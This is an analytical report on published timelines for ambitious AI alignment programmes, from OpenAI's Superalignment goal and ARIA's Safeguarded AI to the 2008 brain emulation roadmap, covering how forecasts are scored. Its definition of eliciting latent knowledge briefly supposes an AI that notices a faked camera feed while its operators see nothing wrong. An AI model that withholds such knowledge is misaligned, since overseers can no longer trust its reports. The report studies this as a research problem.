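# Published Timelines for Ambitious AI Alignment Programmes and What Was Delivered

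## What a research timeline claims and how to check it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is hardest for systems far more capable than their makers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) puts it as a question: "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Common training methods depend on people judging what a system does, so they stop working once people can no longer follow what it is doing.

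An agenda is a line of alignment research with a stated goal and a plan for reaching it. Some agendas have included expected dates for results or demonstrations, or deadlines for researchers to finish. At least six ambitious efforts published such dates.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals, and is meant as groundwork for alignment. *The Plan*, an essay from this area, compares the work to the materials and structural science that builders needed to go from building castles to building skyscrapers.

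Whole brain emulation aims to build a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It usually starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Part of its appeal for alignment is that emulated people could work on the problem for a very long time.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answer. For example, an AI might work out that a camera feed is fake while its operators see nothing wrong.

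Guaranteed-safe AI approaches use a world model (a mathematical description of what the AI's actions would do), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that checks whether the modelled effects meet the specification. They aim to produce a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, backed by a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check.

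The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a similar programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally centred on a gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI act only when there is proof that the action meets a safety specification. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

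AI companies have also set themselves deadlines. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

### Four kinds of date

People often confuse different kinds of date, both in AI and in other fields. OTexts' *1.2 Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, says that businesses confuse forecasts with goals and often set goals without asking whether they are realistic. In software, Microsoft Press' *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* notes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment or a plan to hit a target. For research programmes, it helps to distinguish four kinds of date, because a missed date means something different for each.

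A forecast states when its author expects something to happen, ideally with a probability. "I think there is a 60% chance of a working prototype by 2030" is a forecast. If there is no prototype by the end of 2030, that is a mild surprise and little reason to fault the forecaster, who gave that outcome a 40% chance.

A target is a date its author intends to meet, such as "We will have a working prototype by 2030", but not necessarily the date they think most likely. A team that misses its target has fallen short of its aim, but this doesn't show that it believed something false, since it may have thought all along that the date was a stretch. OpenAI stated its four-year goal with the caveat that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". Targets also tend to be too early. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimate how long their own tasks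 will take but do not underestimate other people's. An outsider should therefore expect a team to run somewhat late against its own target, even before looking at the work.

A needed-by date is the date by which work must be done to be useful, whether or not that is feasible. An author who writes that somebody must have a working prototype by 2030, because dangerous systems will arrive after that, has not promised that anyone will build one. If there is no prototype by 2030, either the world is in danger or the author was wrong about when the danger would start.

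The last kind is the conditional schedule, which holds only if something else happens, such as "With £50 million and twenty engineers, we could have a working prototype by 2030." If the money never arrives, the schedule is untested, even if there is no prototype in 2030. Official statisticians' projections are conditional in the same way. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimate and projection* gives the example of a chain of shops that grows by half every year and reaches 27 shops after the fourth year. The Bureau is calculating how many shops the chain would have at that growth rate, not predicting that it will have 27, so the calculation would still be correct if the chain stopped expanding.

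Published dates often combine several kinds of claim. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, told Filan (2023) in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the team picked four years because the goal felt ambitious but achievable, and because a solution by then could still be useful if AI advanced very fast. The date was therefore both a target and, roughly, an estimate of when a solution would be needed. It was also conditional, because Leike's intermediate steps assumed that AI models would become capable enough to help with the research. OpenAI had also promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. OpenAI had not made the date conditional on that computing power, so a critic could fairly count its absence as part of the failure rather than an excuse for it.

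### What can happen to a date

Seven outcomes cover most cases.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Delivered on time | The stated result exists by the stated date. |
| Delivered late | The stated result exists, but it arrived after the date. |
| Partly delivered | Some of the stated result exists, or a weaker version of it. |
| Abandoned as failing | The team gave up because the approach was not working. |
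| Overtaken | The team dropped the plan because AI progress removed its purpose or its assumptions, and not because the work ran late. |
| Not yet due | The date is still in the future. |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable people could disagree about whether the result has arrived. |

A programme that is still running past its date and has produced nothing fits none of these. It is overdue, and its outcome is unknown.

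The label "overtaken" needs the most care, because it is much more flattering than "abandoned as failing" and the people who choose between the two are usually the people who dropped the plan. Safeguarded AI is a fairly good example of a plan that was overtaken. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme shifted £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification because frontier AI had moved faster than expected. The money went to a neighbouring part of the same programme, which supports the label because it does not look like a retreat. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so one part can be overtaken while another is not yet due.

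How partial results are counted can change a reported success rate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares an AI model's stated confidence on 100 mathematical conjectures with what happened. It counts nine as solved and excludes eight that somebody had already solved. One other result is partial, and two more answers hold only for the problem as written, so the study counts those two as failures. That gives nine successes out of 92, or about 10%. Counting the partial result and the two literal answers as successes would give 13%. Neither figure is wrong, but someone who chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can choose whichever figure they prefer.

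Some forecasts are also too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old long-range forecasts to score and found many unusable. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored without deciding what counts as reliable. Alignment goals tend to be vague in the same way. OpenAI did better than most by adding, in a footnote, that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. That gives readers at least something to look for, though OpenAI did not specify how much of the community had to agree or how anyone would measure it.

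### A programme seven years in

Suppose a programme plans a result in 4 years, and after 7 years it has nothing.

The slip is the time from the planned date to delivery, or to the present if nothing has been delivered. Here it is 7 − 4 = 3 years so far. The final slip would be four years if the result arrived next year and sixteen if it arrived in year 20, and it may never arrive. Statisticians call an observation like this censored, meaning that they know only a lower limit on its value. For example, if a patient is alive at 75 when a medical study ends, researchers can record only that the age at death is at least 75.

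Leaving out the censored cases understates the average slip, because the slowest programmes are the most likely to be missing from a list of finished ones. Suppose one programme delivered a year late, another delivered two years late, and a third is the one above, three years late and still undelivered. The average slip of the two that delivered is 1.5 years. With the third included, the average is at least (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 years, and it rises the longer the third takes to deliver.

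In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland estimated in New Scientist when someone would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They based the estimate on how long 18 other problems, all solved, had taken, and got roughly a 50% chance by 2024. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures, 84 of them still open, and got 41%. The longer list may account for some of the difference, but one would expect including unsolved problems to lower the estimate.

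The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard way to include cases that are still open, and Bergal applied it to a similar list in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. For each age, the method calculates what fraction of the conjectures still open and under observation stayed open through the next step. Multiplying those fractions together gives the share that remain open after any given time. An unsolved conjecture posed fifty years ago counts for fifty years and then leaves the calculation. On Bergal's fitted curve, half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years. Hisano and Sornette's preferred model, a steady 1% chance of proof per year, would put the halfway point at about 69 years. The two estimates differ by nearly half a century despite using overlapping data, and Hisano and Sornette thought the data too thin and the growth in the number of mathematicians too strong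 for a meaningful conclusion.

If the leaders of the invented programme gave themselves a 30% chance at the start of having the result by year 4, then by their own estimate they had a 70% chance of missing that date. The result is still three years late, but we would judge the leaders' judgement quite differently if they had said 90%.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. Someone who forecasts 50% every time always scores 0.25.

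A single good score is weak evidence of skill, since someone who said 30% out of habitual pessimism would get the same score. A better test is calibration, which means that about 30% of the things a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. If ten independent programmes were each correctly given a 30% chance, about three should succeed, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, a little under 3%. Ten failures would therefore count heavily against the forecaster, but one barely counts. For example, 2024 passed without a proof either way on P versus NP, so Hisano and Sornette's 41% scores 0.17, but this shows only that an outcome they gave a 59% chance happened.

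The 30% estimate also needs a date. "30% by year 4" was settled at the end of year 4, but "a 30% chance that this ever works" is still unsettled in year 7 and may remain so for as long as anyone keeps trying.

### Two clocks

Besides the deadline it sets itself, an alignment programme has to deliver before the AI systems it is supposed to make safe arrive. It can miss either deadline and still meet the other. If the invented programme delivers in year 8 instead of year 4, as planned, and the dangerous systems appear in year 15, it is four years late by its own plan but still in time. If the systems had appeared in year 3, even delivering on schedule in year 4 would have been too late to help with the first of them.

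Some forecasts of research success are tied to the arrival of human-level AI rather than to a date. *The Plan* puts the chance of its agenda working "in time" at better than 50/50, and gives a rough median of 10 to 15 years for how long that might be. That range is a guess about when human-level AI will arrive, though it is easy to misread as a schedule for the research. The essay's strategy is to keep working on fundamentals until perhaps 18 to 24 months remain, and then build the best thing that the understanding at that point allows. The odds can't be checked on a fixed date, only once human-level AI arrives, and people may well disagree about when that has happened.

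A programme's schedule can also depend on how fast AI advances. Leike's team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, so it needed AI good enough to do research, and it had found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was not smart enough to be much use. Leike told Filan that if AI progress slowed, the project might take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, the team might not have four years. The bad case is that the capabilities arrive on schedule but the alignment techniques do not. Asked about that case, Leike said the team would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and that what came next would depend on the state of the world. Missing the 2027 deadline would therefore be more worrying if the capabilities had arrived than if AI progress had slowed.

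### A small and selected sample

Six lines of work are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of delivering on time, all six would still miss about 9% of the time, since (2/3)⁶ is roughly 0.09. Six failures would therefore not rule out a one-in-three success rate. The cases also aren't independent, because Guaranteed-safe AI and Safeguarded AI share their central idea, and a jump in AI capabilities can disrupt several plans at once.

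The programmes in this report are also not a random sample of alignment research, because they were included for having published dates. Teams that publish dates may be more confident than other teams, under more pressure from funders, or more candid. It is hard to tell which, and therefore in which direction the sample is biased.

Finally, the people who set the dates do much of the scoring. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, describes this practice at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which takes scoring seriously. Its staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants, and 1,345 of those were ready for scoring, but only 743 had a verdict of true or false. The person who made a prediction usually scored it, and Prieto warns that this may bias the scoring of ambiguous cases and that the unscored predictions are probably not a random subset.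 Predictions that staff had made with over 90% confidence still came true only slightly more than half the time. Most research programmes have no database of predictions, only a date in an old document and sometimes a later document by the same people explaining what happened.

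## The dates in the 2008 brain emulation roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a two-day workshop on whether anyone could emulate a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) combined a paper circulated among the participants with additions they suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap only a first draft.

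Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know whether emulation was feasible and what it would take. They thought it suited this kind of study because the goal was well defined, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away artificial intelligence was. They were interested in emulation for scientific, economic, personal and philosophical reasons. For example, it would test theories of the brain, and copyable workers could transform the economy. Making AI safe was not among their reasons, and the workshop deliberately left social and ethical questions for later. They discussed AI mainly as a competing technology that might arrive first and make emulation less relevant.

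The roadmap's dates are forecasts that Sandberg and Bostrom calculated from a model of computer prices, and they hold only if the model's assumptions are correct. The roadmap set no deadline, and nobody had promised to meet the dates.

### How much detail an emulation needs

An emulation copies the internal workings of a brain as well as its outward behaviour, so the resources it requires depend on how finely it has to copy them. It doesn't have to simulate every atom if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level of detail, large events no longer depend on exactly what the small parts are doing. Computers have this property, so software that imitates an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains lacked it too, emulation would be severely limited or impossible.

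The roadmap uses a version of a scale proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant, with eleven levels numbered from least to most detailed. At level 4, the spiking neural network, the model tracks which neurons connect, how strongly, and when each one fires. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides neurons into compartments and adds voltages, currents and ion channels. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules in a cell's chemistry. The higher levels cover proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions.

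In an informal poll, most participants thought that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped that a cruder model would do, and two suspected that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The poll was small (the roadmap names thirteen participants), and the level required matters a great deal, because by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4.

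### From synapses to a year

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much storage and processing power a computer would need and when such a computer would become affordable. They gave separate dates for memory and processing, with two for processing because supercomputers had been improving faster than commodity machines.

| Level | Operations per second | Processing, commodity trend | Processing, supercomputer trend | Memory |
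|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome (proteins) | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 | 2034 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 | 2069 |

Each date is the earliest year a project with a given budget could buy a big enough computer, if the price trend continues. For processing, the computer must be fast enough to run one human brain at normal speed. The dates are not estimates of when anyone would have a brain model to run on it.

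The spiking network shows how the calculation works. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ connections between them, or about 10,000 connections per neuron. Connections so outnumber neurons that they account for nearly all the work. Each one takes about 10 operations to update, and the model updates it 1,000 times a second:

10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The roadmap has 10¹⁸, which is ten times lower. Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain the difference, and it looks like a slip. They warned that all these figures were rough, and said that a factor of ten moves a date by only about five years.

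To get from 10¹⁸ to a year, they fitted a curve to past computer prices. On the commodity trend, one dollar in year t buys this many million operations per second:

2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

A dollar buys ten times as much computing power every 5.6/0.88 ≈ 6.4 years. A million-dollar machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second must provide 10¹² per dollar. In 2007 a dollar bought 2.33 million, so the number per dollar had to grow by a factor of about 430,000, or 5.6 factors of ten. At 6.4 years each, that takes about 36 years, which gives the table's date of 2042. For 10¹⁹ operations per second, the date would be 2049.

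A larger problem is that the supercomputer dates don't match their stated price. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled these, too, as dates for a $1 million machine, and gave 2019 for a spiking network. But their formula, with a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, gives 2026 at that price and 2019 only for a machine costing about $100 million. That was roughly the price of Roadrunner, the Los Alamos supercomputer they used to calibrate the trend, so they seem to have dated a machine of Roadrunner's class and put the wrong price on it. At $1 million, their later dates of 2033 and 2044 become 2041 and 2052.

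*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also gives advice on large budgets that shows its dates are wrong. It suggests subtracting 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a project that spends $1 billion, which would put the spiking-network machine in 2008. But Roadrunner managed about 10¹⁵ operations per second that year, so $1 billion, ten times its price, would have bought about 10¹⁶, a hundredth of what the model needs.

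Even without these errors, the choice of price trend affects the dates about as much as the neuroscience does. Switching between the two trends moves the date for a spiking network by 23 years, while going from a spiking network to the metabolome adds 25 years on the supercomputer trend.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if modelling the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On the commodity trend, the human date holds only with a budget of around $1 billion, which moves the estimate from 2068 to 2049. They also based a conclusion about emulations on a calculation about computers, so they are partly to blame for how later readers interpreted the dates.

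### The parts without dates

Besides a fast enough computer, brain emulation requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and checking that the model is right.

The roadmap's preferred scanning method is to cut a preserved brain into slices 50 nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes, which would produce about 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a microscope with 1,000 beams, each reading a million voxels a second, was achievable in ten years, or by about 2018. If only a tenth of the brain needed the finest imaging, 1,000 such microscopes could finish in under four years. Slicing the brain would take three and a half years with another 1,000 machines, each ten times as fast as those of 2008. The ten-year estimate, which covers only the microscope, is one of very few dates in the roadmap for anything other than computers.

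Interpreting the scan is harder. Tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre, so one person would need more than 150 billion years to trace a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected software to take over the tracing and learn to find synapses. They were much less sure that anyone could tell from an image how a synapse behaves. Some synapses are "silent" and transmit almost nothing until stimulated, but look the same as active ones under the microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom called inferring behaviour from images the hardest and least understood issue, and gave no date for solving it.

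The neuroscience was incomplete too. Researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 other signalling chemicals, and were still finding more. The roadmap suggests that at the 2008 rate, they would match the remaining known receptors to their chemicals within about twenty years, by the late 2020s. They would then have to measure what each chemical does to a neuron.

Validation means testing each stage against cases where the answer is already known. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that neuroscientists did this only haphazardly, and they wanted it built into the research from the start. They proposed, for example, training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembered the training.

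The roadmap puts the work in order but gives no year for any milestone. Researchers would first develop an automated pipeline from tissue sample to running simulation, testing it on parts of nervous systems. They would then apply it to a very simple organism such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, followed by an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and a human. The roadmap comes closest to a date when it says that a detailed connectome of "the brain" should be possible "in the very near future", without specifying the species. If it meant a human brain, nobody had produced such a connectome by December 2026.

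Sandberg and Bostrom dated improvements in computers because a huge market pays for them, which makes the trend fairly easy to extend. They didn't date solutions to the problems specific to emulation, where progress was hardest to predict because few people worked on them and funding was weak. This was sensible, but it means the roadmap's only detailed timetable is for computer improvements that would have happened without the project.

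Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, that those involved pretty much agreed the document was not a roadmap, because it contained no worked-out plan showing that emulation was possible and feasible (interview, *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation*, 2014). His main complaint was that it concentrated on collecting structural data and neglected system identification, which means working out the rules by which an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. That is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom did single out a version of this problem as the hardest one, although they had no plan for solving it.

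### A date for the whole project

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014) estimated when emulation itself might arrive in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model repeated a calculation 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and counted how often each result came up.

In each scenario, the program samples a required level of detail, centred on electrophysiology, and calculates the computing power needed. It also samples a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices that eventually flattens out because physics limits how good computers can get. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy the required computing power.

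The other two inputs are closer to guesswork. Sandberg assumed that serious work on brain-scale scanning would start within the next 30 years and take about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. Neuroscience, meaning the ability to turn a scan into a working model, starts from the same date but has a standard deviation of 30 years, because he thought it the hardest to estimate. Emulation arrives once all three are ready.

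Suppose research starts in 2025 and sufficient hardware is available in 2041. If scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 38, they are ready in 2037 and 2063. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2063. Waiting for the slowest part delays emulation a long way. If three independent technologies each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be 12.5%.

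In Sandberg's main version, if emulation ever arrives, it has a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. He also tried a different set of historical computer prices, and a trend that never flattens.

| Computing trend | Scenarios where hardware never suffices | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Different price data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
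| Trend that never flattens | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The percentiles leave out the scenarios in which computers never become good enough, so the main version implies a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of emulation by 2064, rather than 50%. The version with different price data has a median five years earlier, but it implies only about a 25% chance by 2059 because computers never become good enough in half of its scenarios. Both figures also assume that the neuroscience problem has a solution. Sandberg thought the probability of that was impossible to estimate and left it out.

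The never-flattening trend gives the latest dates because it follows the slower average growth of many decades, whereas the flattening curves can pick up the faster growth of recent years. The median moves from 2064 to 2115, which seems fairly drastic, although Sandberg wrote that the alternative versions "do not change the conclusions drastically". He was frank about the weakness of the inputs, describing them as "the author's own guesses".

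How much warning people would get depends on which technology arrives last. In the main version of the model, hardware is last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware is last, people will probably see emulated animals years before emulated humans. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, when there would already be enough computing power to run very many copies of an emulation.

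Sandberg's forecast is not yet due. The first of his figures that anyone can check is the 2.4% chance of an emulation before 2040.

### How later writers misread the table

The year 2019 appears three times in the roadmap's estimates for these levels, as the memory date for both a spiking network and electrophysiology and as the supercomputer processing date for a spiking network, so the columns are easy to mix up.

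According to one later summary, if Moore's law continued, computers would have enough capacity for a spiking-network emulation by 2019 and for one with metabolites and neurotransmitters (the metabolome model) by 2029. The 2029 date accounts only for memory, not processing speed. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, a $100 million machine in 2029 would be about 20,000 times too slow for the metabolome model, taking more than five hours to simulate one second of brain activity. A reader on a discussion forum noticed the mistake and gave the processing dates, which are 2033 for electrophysiology and 2044 for the metabolome.

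The reader's correction was right about the mix-up, but it gave only the supercomputer dates, leaving out 2068 and 2087, and called them target dates, though nobody was aiming at them. For 2019, Sandberg and Bostrom had forecast the price of a computer, which can be checked without knowing anything about brains. The correction instead treated the roadmap as predicting that people could carry out a spiking-network emulation that year, and on that reading the forecast failed completely.

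### Emulation as a route to safe AI

The idea that emulation could make AI safer spread among people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI.

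*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, argued mainly that emulation could give researchers more time to design safety measures. She imagined a project four years ahead of its nearest rival. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than biological ones, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time. Emulations would also start out with human values and a familiar psychology, unlike an AI built from scratch. Salamon recommended the roadmap for its account of the technical requirements, but she was unsure whether anyone could make emulation come first. More computing power, better brain imaging and better neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI.

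Shulman (2010) raised another doubt in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that competition could favour groups of copied emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

After the 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute (MIRI's earlier name) held another workshop, and forum users quoted its report in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Participants gave humanity only a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first, so they had a strong reason to want an alternative. But they expected that pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate it.

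By 2023 many people expected AGI much sooner, and some of them reconsidered emulation. In May of that year Sandberg and Allison Duettmann chaired a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the meeting and explicitly presents faster emulation as a safety strategy, provided that AGI is not imminent, that a concerted effort can speed emulation up a lot, and that doing so does not create other dangers. The workshop's three development grants totalled $6,000, far too little to fund a programme.

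The second condition is very demanding. In his workshop talk, David Dalrymple asked what to do about emulation if AI was ten years away, which would mean about 2033. Sandberg's 2014 model gave emulation a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, so a safety programme built on emulation would have needed it about three decades before the model's median date. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome talked about uploading a human brain within five years. The model did not allow for a crash programme driven by fear of AI, and it can't show whether one would work. Still, anyone proposing such a programme would need to explain how it could speed up the neuroscience, where the roadmap expected extra money to help least.

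## Progress toward brain emulation since 2008

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated any animal's brain, even a worm's. Computers are nearly powerful enough to run a simple model of a human brain, and complete maps of some small brains exist, but researchers still can't measure most of what the neurons in a living brain are doing.

### Computing

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a spiking model of a human brain would take a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second. They expected such a computer to cost $1 million by 2019 on the supercomputer trend, or by 2042 on the commodity trend. Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed that speed in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), but it cost $600 million, according to the laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*.

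Frontier therefore reached that speed three years late and at 600 times the stated price. The price comparison is a little unfair, because the 2019 date fits a machine costing about $100 million, and Frontier cost six times that.

The price trend matters more than the single date. Roadrunner, the 2008 machine behind the supercomputer forecast, performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost roughly $100 million. Frontier was about 1,100 times as fast and cost six times as much, so each dollar bought about 180 times as much computing. At that rate, computing per dollar grows tenfold every 6.2 years, compared with 3.7 years on the roadmap's supercomputer trend and 6.4 on its commodity trend, and a $1 million machine would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2039. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two machines and on speeds for high-precision arithmetic, which a spiking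 model may not need. Still, the cautious forecast of 2042 looks fairly good so far. The fastest machine on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, is only twice as fast as Frontier was four years earlier.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, though it was more a test of hardware than a model of anyone's brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the compromises involved. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at 1/120 of normal speed. Each neuron had 600 connections on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as in a human brain. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons.

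Most of the slowdown came from moving signals between GPUs rather than from arithmetic. Schons estimates that even a very simple human brain model would need about 20,000 GPUs and 10¹⁹ operations per second. That operation rate is ten times the figure in the roadmap's table, but roughly what the roadmap's own assumptions should have given.

### Scanning and tracing

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that by about 2018 one electron microscope could read a billion voxels a second. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the best microscopes now read 100 to 200 million, a tenth to a fifth of that speed. The memo estimates that scanning a whole human brain at current speeds would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

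Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, may eventually do better. It swells preserved tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, until synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It can also label many kinds of protein, which electron microscopes mostly can't, and so gives some clues about what each synapse does. By the memo's estimate, the most advanced version would currently be even slower than electron microscopy, taking 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Faster optics could reduce that to 16,000 and the cost to about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the necessary speed and resolution.

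Neuron tracing has become much faster since 2008, when a person took an hour or two to trace a cubic micrometre. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, traces about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, one copy of the program would still take about two million years to trace a human brain.

The slow part is now proofreading, in which people fix the places where software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours. At that rate, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million working years. This is why proofreading makes up most of the mouse connectome budget that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, published in 2023, at $7–21 billion compared with $200–300 million for imaging. According to Schons, PATHFINDER cuts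 the human work by a factor of about 80. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the imaging.

### The maps so far

| Nervous system | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000, plus 600 direct electrical junctions |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 550,000 |
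| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million, detected by software |
| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | millions |

The male fly connectome is the largest of any whole brain so far, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron. The mouse sample has more synapses, but it is only 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. A similar cube of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

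*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the main review of the field since the roadmap, puts the cost of the first worm map at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The price would have to fall to about $10 per neuron to map a mouse for $1 billion, and to about one cent per neuron to map a human for the same amount.

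These maps are the clearest success since 2008, though the roadmap gave no dates to compare them with. Much work remains. Compared with the male fly, a mouse has about 420 times as many neurons and a human about half a million times as many.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but contains much less information about how strongly one affects another, how each neuron responds to its inputs, or how the connections change as the animal learns. It also omits signals that travel outside these connections.

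The best evidence that this matters comes from the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring would predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a map of one worm doesn't quite match recordings from another.

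Recording living neurons would supply much of the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about half the neurons in the worm and 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, and most such recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times the current rate. Doing the same in a human would take about 860,000 times the current mouse rate.

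The roadmap's workaround is to infer how neurons behave from the scan itself, which remains an unsolved problem. Solving it matters more now because Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm has been the obvious first target since 1986, and several groups have tried to simulate it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, built a detailed body and a nervous system to drive it. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to its surroundings. Unlike real worms, it doesn't learn or seek out comfortable temperatures.

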